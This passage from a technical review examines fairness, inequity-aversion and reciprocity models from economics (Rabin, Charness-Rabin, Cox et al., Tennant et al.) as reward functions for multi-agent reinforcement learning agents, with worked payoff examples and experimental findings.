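To see how the targets affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues took one successful population for each game, with an average target of 75°, and recorded 100 games. Agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view. On the whole, the agents still earned a larger share than their targets specified.

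All the agents in this study earned the same reward for an apple. If some earned more per apple, their angles would differ from the others' even if all the agents behaved alike. *Fairness over Equality* deals with this kind of asymmetry in rewards.

### An equality reward with no payoff term

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, based rewards on several moral theories. One of their agents values equality as a virtue. If it earns R_M and its opponent earns R_O, it learns from

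1 − |R_M − R_O|/(R_M + R_O).

Tennant and colleagues present this as a two-agent version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. It is also a function of relative share. Since s is R_M/(R_M + R_O), the fraction equals |2s − 1|, and the whole reward is

1 − 2|s − 1/2|.

The reward is 1 for an equal share and falls linearly to 0 when either player has everything. Unlike ERC, it has no separate term for the agent's own payoff, because Tennant and colleagues used it to replace the reward from the game instead of adding it to that reward. In the ERC example, this would correspond to a player with a = 0, who cares only about share.

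They put this agent into three repeated games, each with two players and two actions. Players can defect out of greed or fear in the prisoner's dilemma, only out of greed in the volunteer's dilemma, and only out of fear in the stag hunt. The table shows the payoffs, followed by the equality reward they produce.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
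| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 (reward 1) | 1, 4 (reward 0.4) | 2, 2 (reward 1) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4, 4 (reward 1) | 2, 5 (reward 0.57) | 1, 1 (reward 1) |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 (reward 1) | 1, 4 (reward 0.4) | 2, 2 (reward 1) |

In all three games, the agent gets the highest reward by choosing the same action as its opponent, and its reward is the same for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, this leads it to equalize payoffs by lowering both. Against a defector, it could cooperate and receive 2 while the other gets 5, but its reward is higher if it defects and both get 1. An ERC player in the same position would cooperate if b/a were below about 43.5, because it also values its own money.

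Tennant and colleagues paired the equality agent with itself and with five other types. One was selfish, one maximised the total, one lost reward for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, and one earned a bonus for cooperating. The last combined the equality reward with the bonus for cooperating. Each pair played 10,000 rounds. The agents saw only the two actions from the previous round and learned with Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They acted at random at first, then relied more and more on the table.

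The researchers measured three outcomes, each summed over all rounds: the total payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, and equality. The equality measure is identical to the equality agent's reward. Two agents that defected in every round of the prisoner's dilemma would get a perfect equality score of 10,000, the same as two that always cooperated, but their total payoff would be 40,000 instead of 60,000. A high equality score is therefore little evidence that the agents solved the dilemma.

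Combining the two rewards removes the indifference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection but makes the agent exploitable. Tennant and colleagues gave equality and the cooperation bonus equal weight and scaled the bonus to match the equality reward. If the bonus is worth 1 before weighting, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting in return, so it should cooperate whatever the other player does. With more than 62.5 percent of the weight on equality, it would defect against defectors and still prefer mutual cooperation.

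*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that some types of moral agent in mixed populations steered selfish ones towards cooperation. The equality reward alone gives an agent no reason to do this, because the reward is already at its maximum when both agents defect.

### Negative totals and changes of scale

All the payoffs in Tennant and colleagues' games are positive, and so are the totals in most laboratory experiments. But learning agents often also face costs and fines, and negative payoffs can make shares meaningless. If two agents have −1 and −3, their shares are 1/4 and 3/4, so the agent that lost more has the larger share. If they have 3 and −2, the shares are 300 percent and −200 percent. If they have 3 and −3, the total is zero, and the ERC rule would count this as an equal division.

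McKee and colleagues' angle has similar problems when rewards fall below zero. Suppose a fine leaves an agent with −50 while the others average 1. The ratio of their average to its reward is −0.02, and an ordinary arctangent turns this into an angle of about −1°, almost the same as for an agent that has taken everything. A version of the arctangent that uses the signs of both rewards would give about 179° instead.

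Totals just above zero also cause problems. When one of five agents eats the first apple, it has 100 percent of the total, the furthest it can be above an equal share. The penalty is the same whether the apple is worth 1 or 0.001, whereas under the Fehr-Schmidt term a low-value apple creates only a small gap. Smoothing doesn't help, since every agent's smoothed reward starts at zero.

A designer might add a constant to every payoff to keep totals positive, but this changes the shares. If every payoff in Test 1 is 10 higher, a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 15 out of 25, only slightly more than half. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the shares but makes money more important relative to them. The table gives the lowest weight at which a player will cooperate with a cooperator.

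| Payoffs in Test 1 | Guilt weight β | ERC ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.4 | 16 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All increased by 10 | 0.4 | 400 |

The guilt weight stays the same because Fehr and Schmidt's function depends on the gaps between payoffs, which grow in proportion to the payoffs and don't change when everyone gets the same bonus.

Training programs often rescale rewards to make learning more stable, so a designer can shift this balance by accident. If an agent has b/a = 50 and the program divides the agent's own payoff by 10 but leaves the share penalty unchanged, the agent behaves as if b/a were 500, and in Test 2 it refuses the larger payoffs it used to accept. One remedy is to divide the agent's own payoff by a fixed reference amount, such as the value of a typical episode, before choosing a and b. If the program later rescales the reward, it must rescale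 the reference amount by the same factor.

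## Rabin's fairness equilibrium and rewards for reciprocity

Inequity aversion and ERC treat a low offer from a greedy proposer the same as an equally low offer from a proposer who had nothing better to give. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) introduced the earliest of the four models, which accounts for the difference between these proposers. Rabin assumed that people give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do both less often as the cost rises. His model covers two-player games in which both players choose at the same time.

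### Why the model needs beliefs

Suppose A and B want to spend an evening together, but A prefers the opera and B prefers a boxing match. A positive number X multiplies every payoff and so sets the stakes.

| | B goes to the opera | B goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the opera | 2X, X | 0, 0 |
| A goes to the boxing | 0, 0 | X, 2X |

A believes that B will go to the boxing. If A also believes that B expects to meet A there, B is not being hostile, and A goes to the boxing too. But if A believes that B expects A to be at the opera, B seems to be giving up a shared evening to spoil A's. When X is below 1, A would rather go to the opera and spoil B's evening in return.

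B does the same thing in both cases, yet A strictly prefers a different response in each. No table of payoffs for the four outcomes can produce both preferences. Rabin therefore made player i's utility depend on actions and two beliefs: what i thinks j will do, and what i thinks j expects i to do.

### Measuring kindness

To find out how kind i is being to j, start with what i believes j will do and list the payoff pairs that i could then bring about. Let π_j^h be the most that j could get. Let π_j^l be the least that j could get from a Pareto-efficient pair, meaning one that i could not replace with another that is better for one player and no worse for the other. The equitable payoff is halfway between them:

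π_j^e = (π_j^h + π_j^l)/2.

Kindness is the difference between what i gives j and this equitable payoff, divided by the whole range of payoffs that i could have given:

f_i = (π_j − π_j^e)/(π_j^h − π_j^min),

where π_j^min is the least j could get from any of i's actions, efficient or not. If i's choice can't affect j's payoff, f_i is zero.

In *Social Preferences*, Dean (2017) illustrates the measure with a player who has four actions. The highest payoff for j is 9 and the lowest efficient payoff is 1, so the equitable payoff is 5.

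| i receives | j receives | Kindness of i |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.6 |

The last action is wasteful, because every other action is better for both players. If it counted towards the equitable payoff, that payoff would fall to 4, and the second action would count as kind only because player i had avoided doing pointless damage. Kindness always lies between −1 and +0.5, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change it.

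Player i judges j's kindness by the same formula with the roles reversed. What j could have given i depends on what j expected i to do, so i's estimate of j's kindness, written f̃_j, uses both beliefs.

### Utility and equilibrium

Player i maximises

U_i = π_i + f̃_j(1 + f_i).

The term f̃_j is positive if i believes that j is kind and negative if i believes that j is unkind, so i gains by treating j the same way. In a fairness equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises that player's utility given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. The beliefs stay fixed when a player considers switching to another action.

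Rabin notes that the shorter formula π_i + f̃_j f_i would lead to the same choices, because a player can't change f̃_j by changing their own action. He kept the extra f̃_j so that a player who is treated unkindly ends up worse off, even after taking revenge.

The extra term could affect the behaviour of an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly, because the agent's actions now may change how the partner treats it later. In Test 1, the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has a kindness of +0.5 and defecting −0.5. The shorter formula therefore adds 0.25 to the agent's reward whether both cooperate or both defect. The full formula adds 0.75 for mutual cooperation and subtracts 0.25 for mutual defection, which gives the agent a reason to seek a friendly relationship.

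### Test 1 and the size of the payoffs

Multiply every payoff in Test 1 by X. If B cooperates, A can give B either 3X or nothing, so the equitable payoff is 1.5X, and A's kindness is +0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. If B defects, A can give B either 5X or X, and the two kindness values are the same. A's utility is therefore:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3X + 0.75 | −0.75 |
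| A defects | 5X + 0.25 | X − 0.25 |

Defecting is always the better reply to a defector, so mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at every X. Cooperating is at least as good a reply to a cooperator only if 3X + 0.75 ≥ 5X + 0.25, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when X is at most 0.25. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, solve the same game and confirm that it has no other pure-strategy equilibrium.

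With the original payoffs, X is 1 and the players defect. A designer could restore the cooperative equilibrium by multiplying the kindness term by at least 4, which has the same effect as dividing the payoffs by 4.

Even then, cooperation requires trust. If B cooperates with probability p, A does at least as well by cooperating only when

p ≥ (0.5 + X)/(1 − X).

| X | Lowest chance of B cooperating that makes A cooperate |
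|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 58% |

At the threshold, A is indifferent, which creates further equilibria in which both players randomise. In a version of the dilemma with slightly different payoffs, Baumann and Baumann found one in which each player cooperates with probability 3/4 when X is 1/7.

The threshold stays above one half however small X becomes. This is a problem for learning agents, which usually begin by acting roughly at random. If both cooperate half the time, their average kindness is zero, so the kindness term gives neither a reason to cooperate, and the material payoffs favour defection. A designer who used this reward would probably have to start the agents with cooperative partners.

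### Mutual help and mutual harm

Rabin proves several results that apply beyond the prisoner's dilemma. He calls an outcome mutual-max if each player, given the other's action, maximizes the other's payoff, and mutual-min if each minimizes it. In Test 1, mutual cooperation is mutual-max and mutual defection is mutual-min.

A Nash equilibrium of the material game that is also a mutual-max or mutual-min outcome is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, because the same action serves both self-interest and reciprocity. When the stakes are very small, the fairness equilibria are roughly the mutual-max and mutual-min outcomes, whether or not they are Nash equilibria. When the stakes are very large, the fairness equilibria are roughly the Nash equilibria, because the kindness term is bounded and material payoffs outweigh it.

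When stakes are small, Rabin's model can produce outcomes that selfish players would avoid. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −2X. If only one dares, that driver gets 2X and the other gets nothing. If both swerve, each gets X. A selfish driver who expects the other to dare will swerve. Under Rabin's utility function, the best reply also depends on what the driver thinks the other expects. If both dare and each expects the other to dare, each sees the other as accepting a crash in order to do harm, which is maximally unkind (f̃_j = −1). Daring then gives a utility of −2X and swerving gives −1, so a crash is an equilibrium whenever X is below 0.5. Daring is less unkind if the driver who dares expects the other to swerve. In that case f̃_j is −0.5, and swerving is the better reply as long as X is above 0.25.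 Both swerving is also an equilibrium when X is below 0.5, and the model does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

The model is also biased towards hostility. In every fairness equilibrium, either both players are kind or neither is, and Rabin claims that every game has at least one where neither is. He explains that self-interest can tempt a player to be unkind to a kind partner but never to be kind, since kindness requires a sacrifice. His existence proof assumes that kindness changes smoothly with beliefs, which the formula above doesn't guarantee. Baumann and Baumann know of no game without a fairness equilibrium, but they also know of no proof that every game has one.

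In another of Rabin's examples, two shoppers find the last two cans of soup, and each either grabs or shares. The material payoff is one can each whether both grab or both share, but each shopper gets 1 more unit of utility when both share, because the kindness term is 0.75 instead of −0.25. Rabin wanted to count this as a real gain in well-being.

### Test 2 and help that costs nothing

In Test 2, the other player has no move, so they can't be kind or unkind. Since f̃_j is zero, the chooser's utility is just the material payoff, and the chooser takes 5 and lets the other player have 9. This is the better outcome for both, but the chooser picks it out of self-interest alone. By the same reasoning, the model predicts that the dictator in a dictator game keeps everything, although many people in that role give some away.

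Taking the unequal option doesn't count as kindness either. It is the only efficient option, so the equitable payoff for the other player is 9, and giving them exactly 9 has a kindness of zero. Choosing the equal option would have a kindness of −1. If the chooser still held earlier unkindness against the other player, they could punish them by choosing the equal option. But at the stakes in Test 2, even maximal unkindness would only make the chooser indifferent between the two options.

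The ultimatum game shows more clearly how the actions a player didn't take affect the result. Dean considers an offer of 20 percent of a sum worth 1 unit. If 20 percent was the most the proposer could offer, the responder accepts. If the proposer could have offered everything, the same offer is unkind and the responder rejects it. Extending his calculation to a sum worth P units gives 1/(1 + 2P) as the lowest share a responder accepts when both players' beliefs are correct. This is a third of the money when P is 1 but less than 5 percent when P is 10. Rabin gets the same pattern for a monopolist, who can take almost the whole gain from a sale when the stakes are large.

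Rabin's measure can fail to count trust as kindness. Suppose two partners have earned 10X together. Player 1 can dissolve the partnership, which pays each of them 5X, or leave the money in the project and trust player 2. Player 2 can then share, so that each gets 6X, or grab all 12X. If player 1 expects player 2 to share, trusting is better for both players than dissolving. Trusting therefore has a kindness of zero, so player 2 has no kindness to return and grabs the money. Rabin admits that people would plausibly cooperate here and suggests that a better model might reward trust directly.

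An agent with this reward would have the same blind spot in a version of Test 1 where B moves second and copies whatever A does. Cooperating then gives both players 3 and defecting gives both 1, so A's cooperation counts as sensible rather than kind, and B gets no bonus for returning it.

### Using the formula as a reward

To compute this reward, a training program needs each agent's alternative actions and the payoff each would have given the other agent. It can read these payoffs from a table in a small game, but in a game such as Cleanup it would have to estimate them for many possible behaviours. It also needs an estimate of what each agent expects the other to do. In Test 1, beliefs about what the other player expects make no difference, because cooperating is equally kind either way, so the designer can compute the reward from the two actions alone. In the opera example, however, an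 agent that misjudged what its partner expected would treat an innocent choice as unkind.

As with ERC, rescaling the rewards can change what the agents do. If a training program divides all the rewards in Test 1 by 5, X is 0.2 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If someone later removes this step without changing the kindness term, mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Rabin suggests multiplying the kindness term by a factor that grows with the stakes, but more slowly than they do, because he thinks people become more selfish when more money is involved. A designer doesn't need to imitate this and can make the factor proportional to the stakes, so that rescaling has no effect.

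Rabin also describes a version that adds some unconditional altruism by replacing f̃_j with w + (1 − w)f̃_j, where w is between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1/3 would suit many agents. In Test 1, such an agent cooperates with cooperators at any X up to 1/3. Against defectors, it acts in its own interest and gives up no payoff for revenge. In chicken, two such agents can still get stuck crashing, but only when X is at most 1/6 instead of 1/2.

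With more than two agents, it isn't clear what the reward should be. A player who contributes to a public good helps free-riders as well as other contributors, and Rabin leaves open whether a reciprocal player should then contribute or hold back.

### Reciprocity when players take turns

Most learning agents act in sequence and see at least some of what others have done, so the order of moves matters. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) shows that Rabin's model can give implausible answers in such games. In a prisoner's dilemma where B moves after seeing A's choice, one of the model's equilibria has B cooperating whatever A does, provided the stakes are small enough. In experiments, people almost never repay a defection with cooperation. The model allows this equilibrium because it doesn't require B's planned response to a defection to be sensible when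 A never defects.

Requiring B to respond sensibly at every point doesn't fix this, because cooperating after A defects would still be sensible if B still believed that A was kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore require players to revise their beliefs as the game unfolds. B must treat a defection as deliberate, conclude that A is unkind and respond accordingly. They also extend the theory to any number of players and prove that an equilibrium always exists. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* tested the theory on people whose beliefs the experimenters had measured. About 80 percent of first movers acted consistently with either self-interest or reciprocity, and most of the others were kinder than the theory predicts.

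The definition of kindness is still being revised. In *Modelling Kindness* (2018), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger argue that their measure is better than Rabin's, but adjust it to remove a flaw that Isoni and Sugden found. In *Reciprocity* (2025), Battigalli teaches Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 theory for games in which a follower responds to a leader's move.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine intentions with a concern for outcomes. They measure j's kindness to i by multiplying the payoff difference, π_i − π_j, by an intention factor, which is 1 if j acted fully intentionally and lower otherwise. They based this on a questionnaire in which 111 students rated ways of dividing 10 Swiss francs on a scale from −100 to +100. When the other person kept 8 francs, the average rating was about −72 if that person could have chosen any division and about −32 if they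 had no choice, so the students still considered an unequal result somewhat unkind even if nobody intended it.

In Test 2, Rabin's measure assigns the other player a kindness of zero. Falk and Fischbacher's measure can assign negative kindness if the chooser expects to end up 4 behind, even though the other player did nothing. An agent with this measure could therefore punish its partner for bad luck, as an envious agent does.

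### Reciprocity without beliefs

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, consider belief-based models "intractable in most applications" because they are complex and have many equilibria. They replace beliefs with an emotional state that depends on what the other player has done. In its simplest form, their utility function is the altruist's formula,

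U_i = π_i + wπ_j,

but the weight w rises after good treatment and falls after bad treatment, and can become negative. (They write it θ, a letter kept here for Charness and Rabin.) It can also depend on the players' relative status.

The best payoff i can still secure after j's move determines whether j has treated i well or badly. Cox and colleagues subtract a neutral reference payoff from it and can divide the difference by the range of such payoffs that j could have left open to i. If R is the result, a simple rule for the weight is w = w_0 + kR, where w_0 is i's general goodwill and k is how strongly i reacts.

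Cox and colleagues fitted a more flexible version to 220 pairs of choices from an experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann. One player, acting as a firm, chose how much to produce, and a second firm saw this choice before choosing its own output. The more the first firm produced, the less profit it left for the second. In 125 cases the second firm produced more than was best for its own profit, which lowered the price and hurt the first firm. It produced less than was best in only 21 cases. The estimates imply that the second firm put a weight of about 0.14 on the first firm's profit after the first firm had produced 4 units, and about −0.42 after it had produced 12. The neutral output was about 5.7 units, well below the 8 that selfish firms would each produce if they chose at the same time. Cox and colleagues caution that this figure mixes what people regarded as fair with any general ill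 will towards a rival.

In the version of Test 1 where B moves second, the simple rule produces an agent that copies its partner. The best payoff B can get is 5 after A cooperates and 1 after A defects. With a neutral payoff of 3, R is therefore +0.5 after cooperation and −0.5 after defection. If B has no general goodwill, it repays cooperation when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, which requires k to be at least 4/3, and it always repays defection with defection. A selfish A that learns this will cooperate. In Test 2, the other player has done nothing, so R is zero and the chooser takes the larger payoffs unless w_0 is below −0.2.

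This rule has three advantages over Rabin's. It requires no estimate of anyone's beliefs. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change any choice, because R stays the same and w multiplies a payoff. It also handles trust better, because B responds to what A's move made possible for B, whether or not A expected to profit from it. But the designer has to choose the neutral payoff, and setting it too high produces an agent that responds to ordinary treatment as if it were unkind.

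### Learning agents that reciprocate

Researchers have also built reciprocity into learning agents by measuring how much one agent's actions help another. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles et al., 2019) adapts tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, to games such as Cleanup, which have no single cooperative move to copy. The researchers trained some agents, called imitators, to match how helpful their partners had been overall. In one version, the researchers wrote a measure of helpfulness for each game. In another, a neural network learned to estimate how much an action changed the other agents' expected future rewards.

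The imitators trained alongside selfish agents in a two-player game and in five-player dilemmas. A selfish agent that helped an imitator received help in return, so helping became profitable without a social term in the selfish agent's reward, and the groups reached more cooperative outcomes. Like the single envious agent that changed the behaviour of four others in Harvest, the imitators influence their partners, but they do so by giving or withholding help instead of imposing fines. Matching alone doesn't favour cooperation, because an imitator that is as unhelpful as its partner has matched it perfectly. Any pressure to cooperate has to come from the partner's own interest in receiving help.

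Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) took a similar approach in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how the other agent's actions have affected their own returns. They receive an extra reward for raising the other agent's return after that agent has helped them, and for lowering its return after it has harmed them. Rabin's utility function also rewards returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm, but it uses beliefs about intentions where Reciprocators use estimated effects on returns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins, Reciprocators led self-interested agents learning alongside them to cooperate. Unlike some earlier methods for influencing another learner, this one doesn't require access to the other agent's learning algorithm.

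An agent can't tell deliberate harm from an accident by estimating the effect on its return, because being blocked by mistake lowers that return as much as being blocked on purpose. If both agents reciprocate, a single accident or bad estimate could set off a round of retaliation in which they harm each other deliberately. Some unconditional goodwill, like the w in Rabin's altruistic version or the w_0 in the rule without beliefs, would make the first retaliation less likely.

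## Charness and Rabin's model of welfare and reciprocity

Rabin's 1993 formula gives a player no reason to help someone who has done them neither good nor harm. Rabin later rejected this assumption. In Charness and Rabin's model, from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), players start with goodwill towards everyone, especially whoever has least, and feel less of it towards people who behave badly.

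Charness and Rabin also doubted that inequity aversion deserved its good reputation, because economists had tested it mostly on games like the ultimatum game. In these games, a responder who rejects an offer is always both reducing inequality and reacting to a stingy proposer, so the rejection could come from a dislike of inequality or from anger. Charness and Rabin designed games that separate these two motives.

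### The two-player function

In their model, player i's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U_i = (1 − ρ)π_i + ρπ_j when i is ahead,

U_i = (1 − σ)π_i + σπ_j when i is behind.

If j has misbehaved, the weight on j's payoff falls by θ, to ρ − θ or σ − θ. When the two payoffs are equal, the weights make no difference.

In a working paper from January 2000, Charness and Rabin write the same function without θ as π_i + ρ(π_j − π_i) when i is ahead and π_i + σ(π_j − π_i) when i is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's two-player function has exactly this form, with β = ρ and α = −σ. Other preferences correspond to other ranges of ρ and σ, with θ at zero:

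| Preference | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | zero or below | no higher than ρ |
| Inequity-averse | between 0 and 1 | below zero |
| Equally altruistic when ahead or behind | above zero | equal to ρ |
| Social-welfare | above zero, at most 1 | above zero, no higher than ρ |

A competitive player wants to do well compared with the other player, even when already ahead. A player with social-welfare preferences always wants both players to have more, but cares more about the other's payoff when the other has less. Charness and Rabin group ERC with inequity aversion because it also favours equal payoffs, but no fixed ρ and σ can reproduce ERC's curved penalty.

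### Groups of any size

For n players, Charness and Rabin define social welfare as a mixture of the lowest payoff and the total:

W = δ·min(π_1, …, π_n) + (1 − δ)(π_1 + … + π_n).

Player i's utility then mixes social welfare with i's own payoff:

V_i = (1 − λ)π_i + λW.

A player with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 gives their own payoff no extra weight. Setting δ = 1 gives pure maximin, and δ = 0 gives concern only for the total payoff.

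With two players, the lowest payoff is π_j when i is ahead and π_i when i is behind. Substituting these into V_i gives

V_i = (1 − λδ)π_i + λπ_j when i is ahead,

V_i = π_i + λ(1 − δ)π_j when i is behind.

(The paper prints λδ instead of λ as the last weight in the first line, but its final formulas are correct.) In both lines the weights add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by this sum turns V_i into a weighted average, with

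ρ = λ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) and σ = λ(1 − δ)/(1 + λ(1 − δ)).

| λ | δ | ρ | σ | What the player maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | own payoff |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the total |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the lower payoff |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | a mixture of all three |

A designer who starts from ρ and σ can compute δ = 1 − σ/ρ and λ = ρ/(1 − σ). Raising λ increases both ρ and σ, while raising δ increases ρ and lowers σ.

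In groups, δ also affects how easily others can exploit a player. In the earlier public goods example, each token costs its contributor 0.6 and adds 0.6 to the group's total. If the other three players contribute everything, a token from the fourth raises the lowest payoff by 0.4, and contributing is worthwhile when λ is at least 3/(6 − δ). This threshold is 0.5 if the player's social concern is only for the total (δ = 0) and 0.6 if it is only for the minimum (δ = 1). If the other three contribute nothing, each token the fourth contributes lowers the lowest payoff, which is the contributor's own, by 0.6. Contributing is then worthwhile only if λ(1 − δ) is at least 0.5, so a player with δ above 0.5 never contributes alone.

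### Demerits for bad conduct

The two-player function doesn't define misbehaviour. The paper's appendix attempts this with a demerit d_j between 0 and 1 for each player. The higher j's demerit, the less the others care about j's payoff:

U_i = (1 − λ)π_i + λ[δ·min(π_i, lowest π_j + b·d_j) + (1 − δ)(π_i + Σ_j max(1 − k·d_j, 0)π_j) − f·Σ_j d_j π_j].

The constants b, k and f are zero or positive. If b is large, a badly behaved player is counted as well off, so their low payoff no longer sets the minimum. If k is large, their payoff is left out of the total. If f is positive, player i may want to make them worse off.

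To find j's demerit, the others ask how much weight g_j on social welfare would explain what j did. They compare it with λ*, the weight they think a decent person should have, and

d_j = max(λ* − g_j, 0).

In Test 1, the prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.5 and no earlier demerits, a player with a weight of at least 0.5 on social welfare would cooperate with a cooperator. A defector must therefore have a weight between 0 and 0.5. If λ* is 0.6, the theory allows the defector's demerit to be anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

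Demerits and players' strategies depend on each other. In a reciprocal-fairness equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises U_i given the demerits, and the demerits are consistent with the strategies. Charness and Rabin prove that every game has at least one such equilibrium. If every player's λ is at least as high as λ*, each equilibrium of the model without demerits is also an equilibrium of the full model. If λ* is very high, failure to cooperate may be the only equilibrium, because everyone falls short of the standard and loses the others' concern.

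Demerits can't be negative, so unusual kindness earns no extra concern. Charness and Rabin chose this restriction because of their experimental results.

### Experiments that separate the motives

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999. Their 467 participants made 1,697 decisions and received money for one or two randomly chosen outcomes. Participants played each game in both roles, with a different partner each time. In games with two movers, player B chose without knowing whether player A had left the decision to B, but knew that the choice would count only if A had.

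The table below covers the seven two-player games in which only one player had a choice, combining two sessions of the same game. Each pair gives the chooser's payoff first, and the last column gives the weights at which the alternative is at least as good.

| First option | Alternative | Chose the alternative | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% | σ ≥ 0 |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 49% | σ ≥ 0.07 |
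| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% | ρ ≥ 0.2 |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% | 3ρ + 2σ ≥ 1 |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 22% | ρ ≥ 0.5 |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% | σ ≤ −0.33 |

In the first game, the chooser could give the other player 350 more at no cost. An inequity-averse chooser would refuse, and 31 percent did. This was the study's strongest evidence for inequity aversion, although some who refused may have been competitive. In the second game, about half the choosers gave up 25 to put the other player far ahead of them, which Fehr and Schmidt's model and ERC both rule out.

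The last game offers the same choice that a responder faces with an 80/20 split in the ultimatum game, except that no proposer picked the split. Under the distribution of envy weights in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, 70 percent of people would destroy the money, but none of the 36 participants did.

Charness and Rabin then counted how many choices were consistent with each type of preference. In the games with one decision-maker, social-welfare preferences were consistent with 97 percent of the 232 choices, inequity aversion with 75 percent and selfishness with 68 percent. A model that allows more choices automatically does better on this measure, so they also calculated each model's accuracy in the cases where it allowed only one of the two options. Social-welfare preferences correctly predicted the choice in 87 percent of these cases, selfishness in 64 percent and inequity aversion in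 46 percent.

Games with three players tested whether people care how payoffs are divided among the others. In one game, the chooser could take 600 while the others got 900 and 300, or all three could get 575. The chooser's payoff equals the average in both cases, so an ERC player would take the extra 25. But 54 percent of choosers took the equal division, which both maximin and Fehr and Schmidt's model allow.

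In two other games, a third player who didn't know their own fixed payment divided money between two others. When the options were 400 each or 750 and 375, 46 percent chose 400 each. When they were 400 each or 1,200 and nothing, 82 percent chose 400 each. If the chooser's own payment isn't the lowest, choosing 400 each requires δ of at least 0.93 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. Most people therefore seem to care about both the lowest payment and the total paid, and many put most of the weight on the lowest.

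### Responses to kind and selfish moves

To measure reciprocity, Charness and Rabin gave B the same choice after different moves by A. In the games below, B could take 400 for each player or give up 25 so that A got 750. The table shows how often B gave up the 25.

| What A gave up to let B choose | Barcelona | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because A had no move | 48% | 50% |
| 725 to 800 for A and nothing for B | 38% | 39% |
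| 550 for each player | 7% | 18% |

In the second row, A gave up a sure payoff that would have left B with nothing, but this didn't make B more generous. In the third row, A gave up a good equal split in the hope of getting 750, and most of B's generosity disappeared. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal": people stop making sacrifices for someone who has acted selfishly.

The pattern holds across all the games in which B could make a sacrifice to help A. B did so in 44 percent of cases when A had made no meaningful choice, 36 percent after A had helped B, and 11 percent after A had hurt B by behaving badly. The last figure comes from only two games and 66 decisions. Charness and Rabin suggest that people may feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else has also made a choice, which could explain why B wasn't more generous after A had helped.

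In one apparent exception, the share of B players who gave A 350 more at no cost to themselves rose from 69 to 94 percent after A had given up 750 to let B choose. The two sessions took place in different cities, so differences between the participants may explain some of the increase. Another result looked like a reward for kindness, but a further comparison did not support that reading. Only 22 percent of participants preferred 400 each to 800 for themselves when A had no move, compared with 55 percent after a generous move by A. But the figure was 56 percent even when A had given up only an outcome that paid A nothing, which was no favour to B.

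Punishment was also rare. When A turned down 500 for each player and left B with the 80/20 split, 9 percent of B players destroyed the money. When A turned down 750 each, 12 percent did. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that similar studies find higher rejection rates and that they can't explain the difference, so their evidence that people rarely punish is weaker than their evidence that people withdraw help.

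### Estimates of ρ, σ and θ

Charness and Rabin estimated the weights from all 903 choices by B in the two-player games. They assumed that everyone has the same weights and sometimes makes mistakes, with larger mistakes less likely than smaller ones. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the t-statistics reported in the paper.

| Version | ρ | σ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight ahead and behind | 0.212 (0.029) | 0.212 (0.029) | – |
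| Outcomes only | 0.423 (0.017) | −0.014 (0.019) | – |
| Outcomes and misbehaviour | 0.424 (0.015) | 0.023 (0.021) | 0.111 (0.036) |

The paper reports θ as −0.111. Under the paper's definition, a negative θ would increase concern for someone who has misbehaved, but the text describes a decrease, so the regression probably coded misbehaviour with the opposite sign.

On average, people put a large weight on the other player's payoff when ahead and almost none when behind. If the other player has misbehaved, the two weights fall to about 0.31 and −0.09. In the model for groups, the estimates in the last row imply λ of about 0.43 and δ of about 0.95, so utility is close to a mixture of one's own payoff and the lowest payoff in the group.

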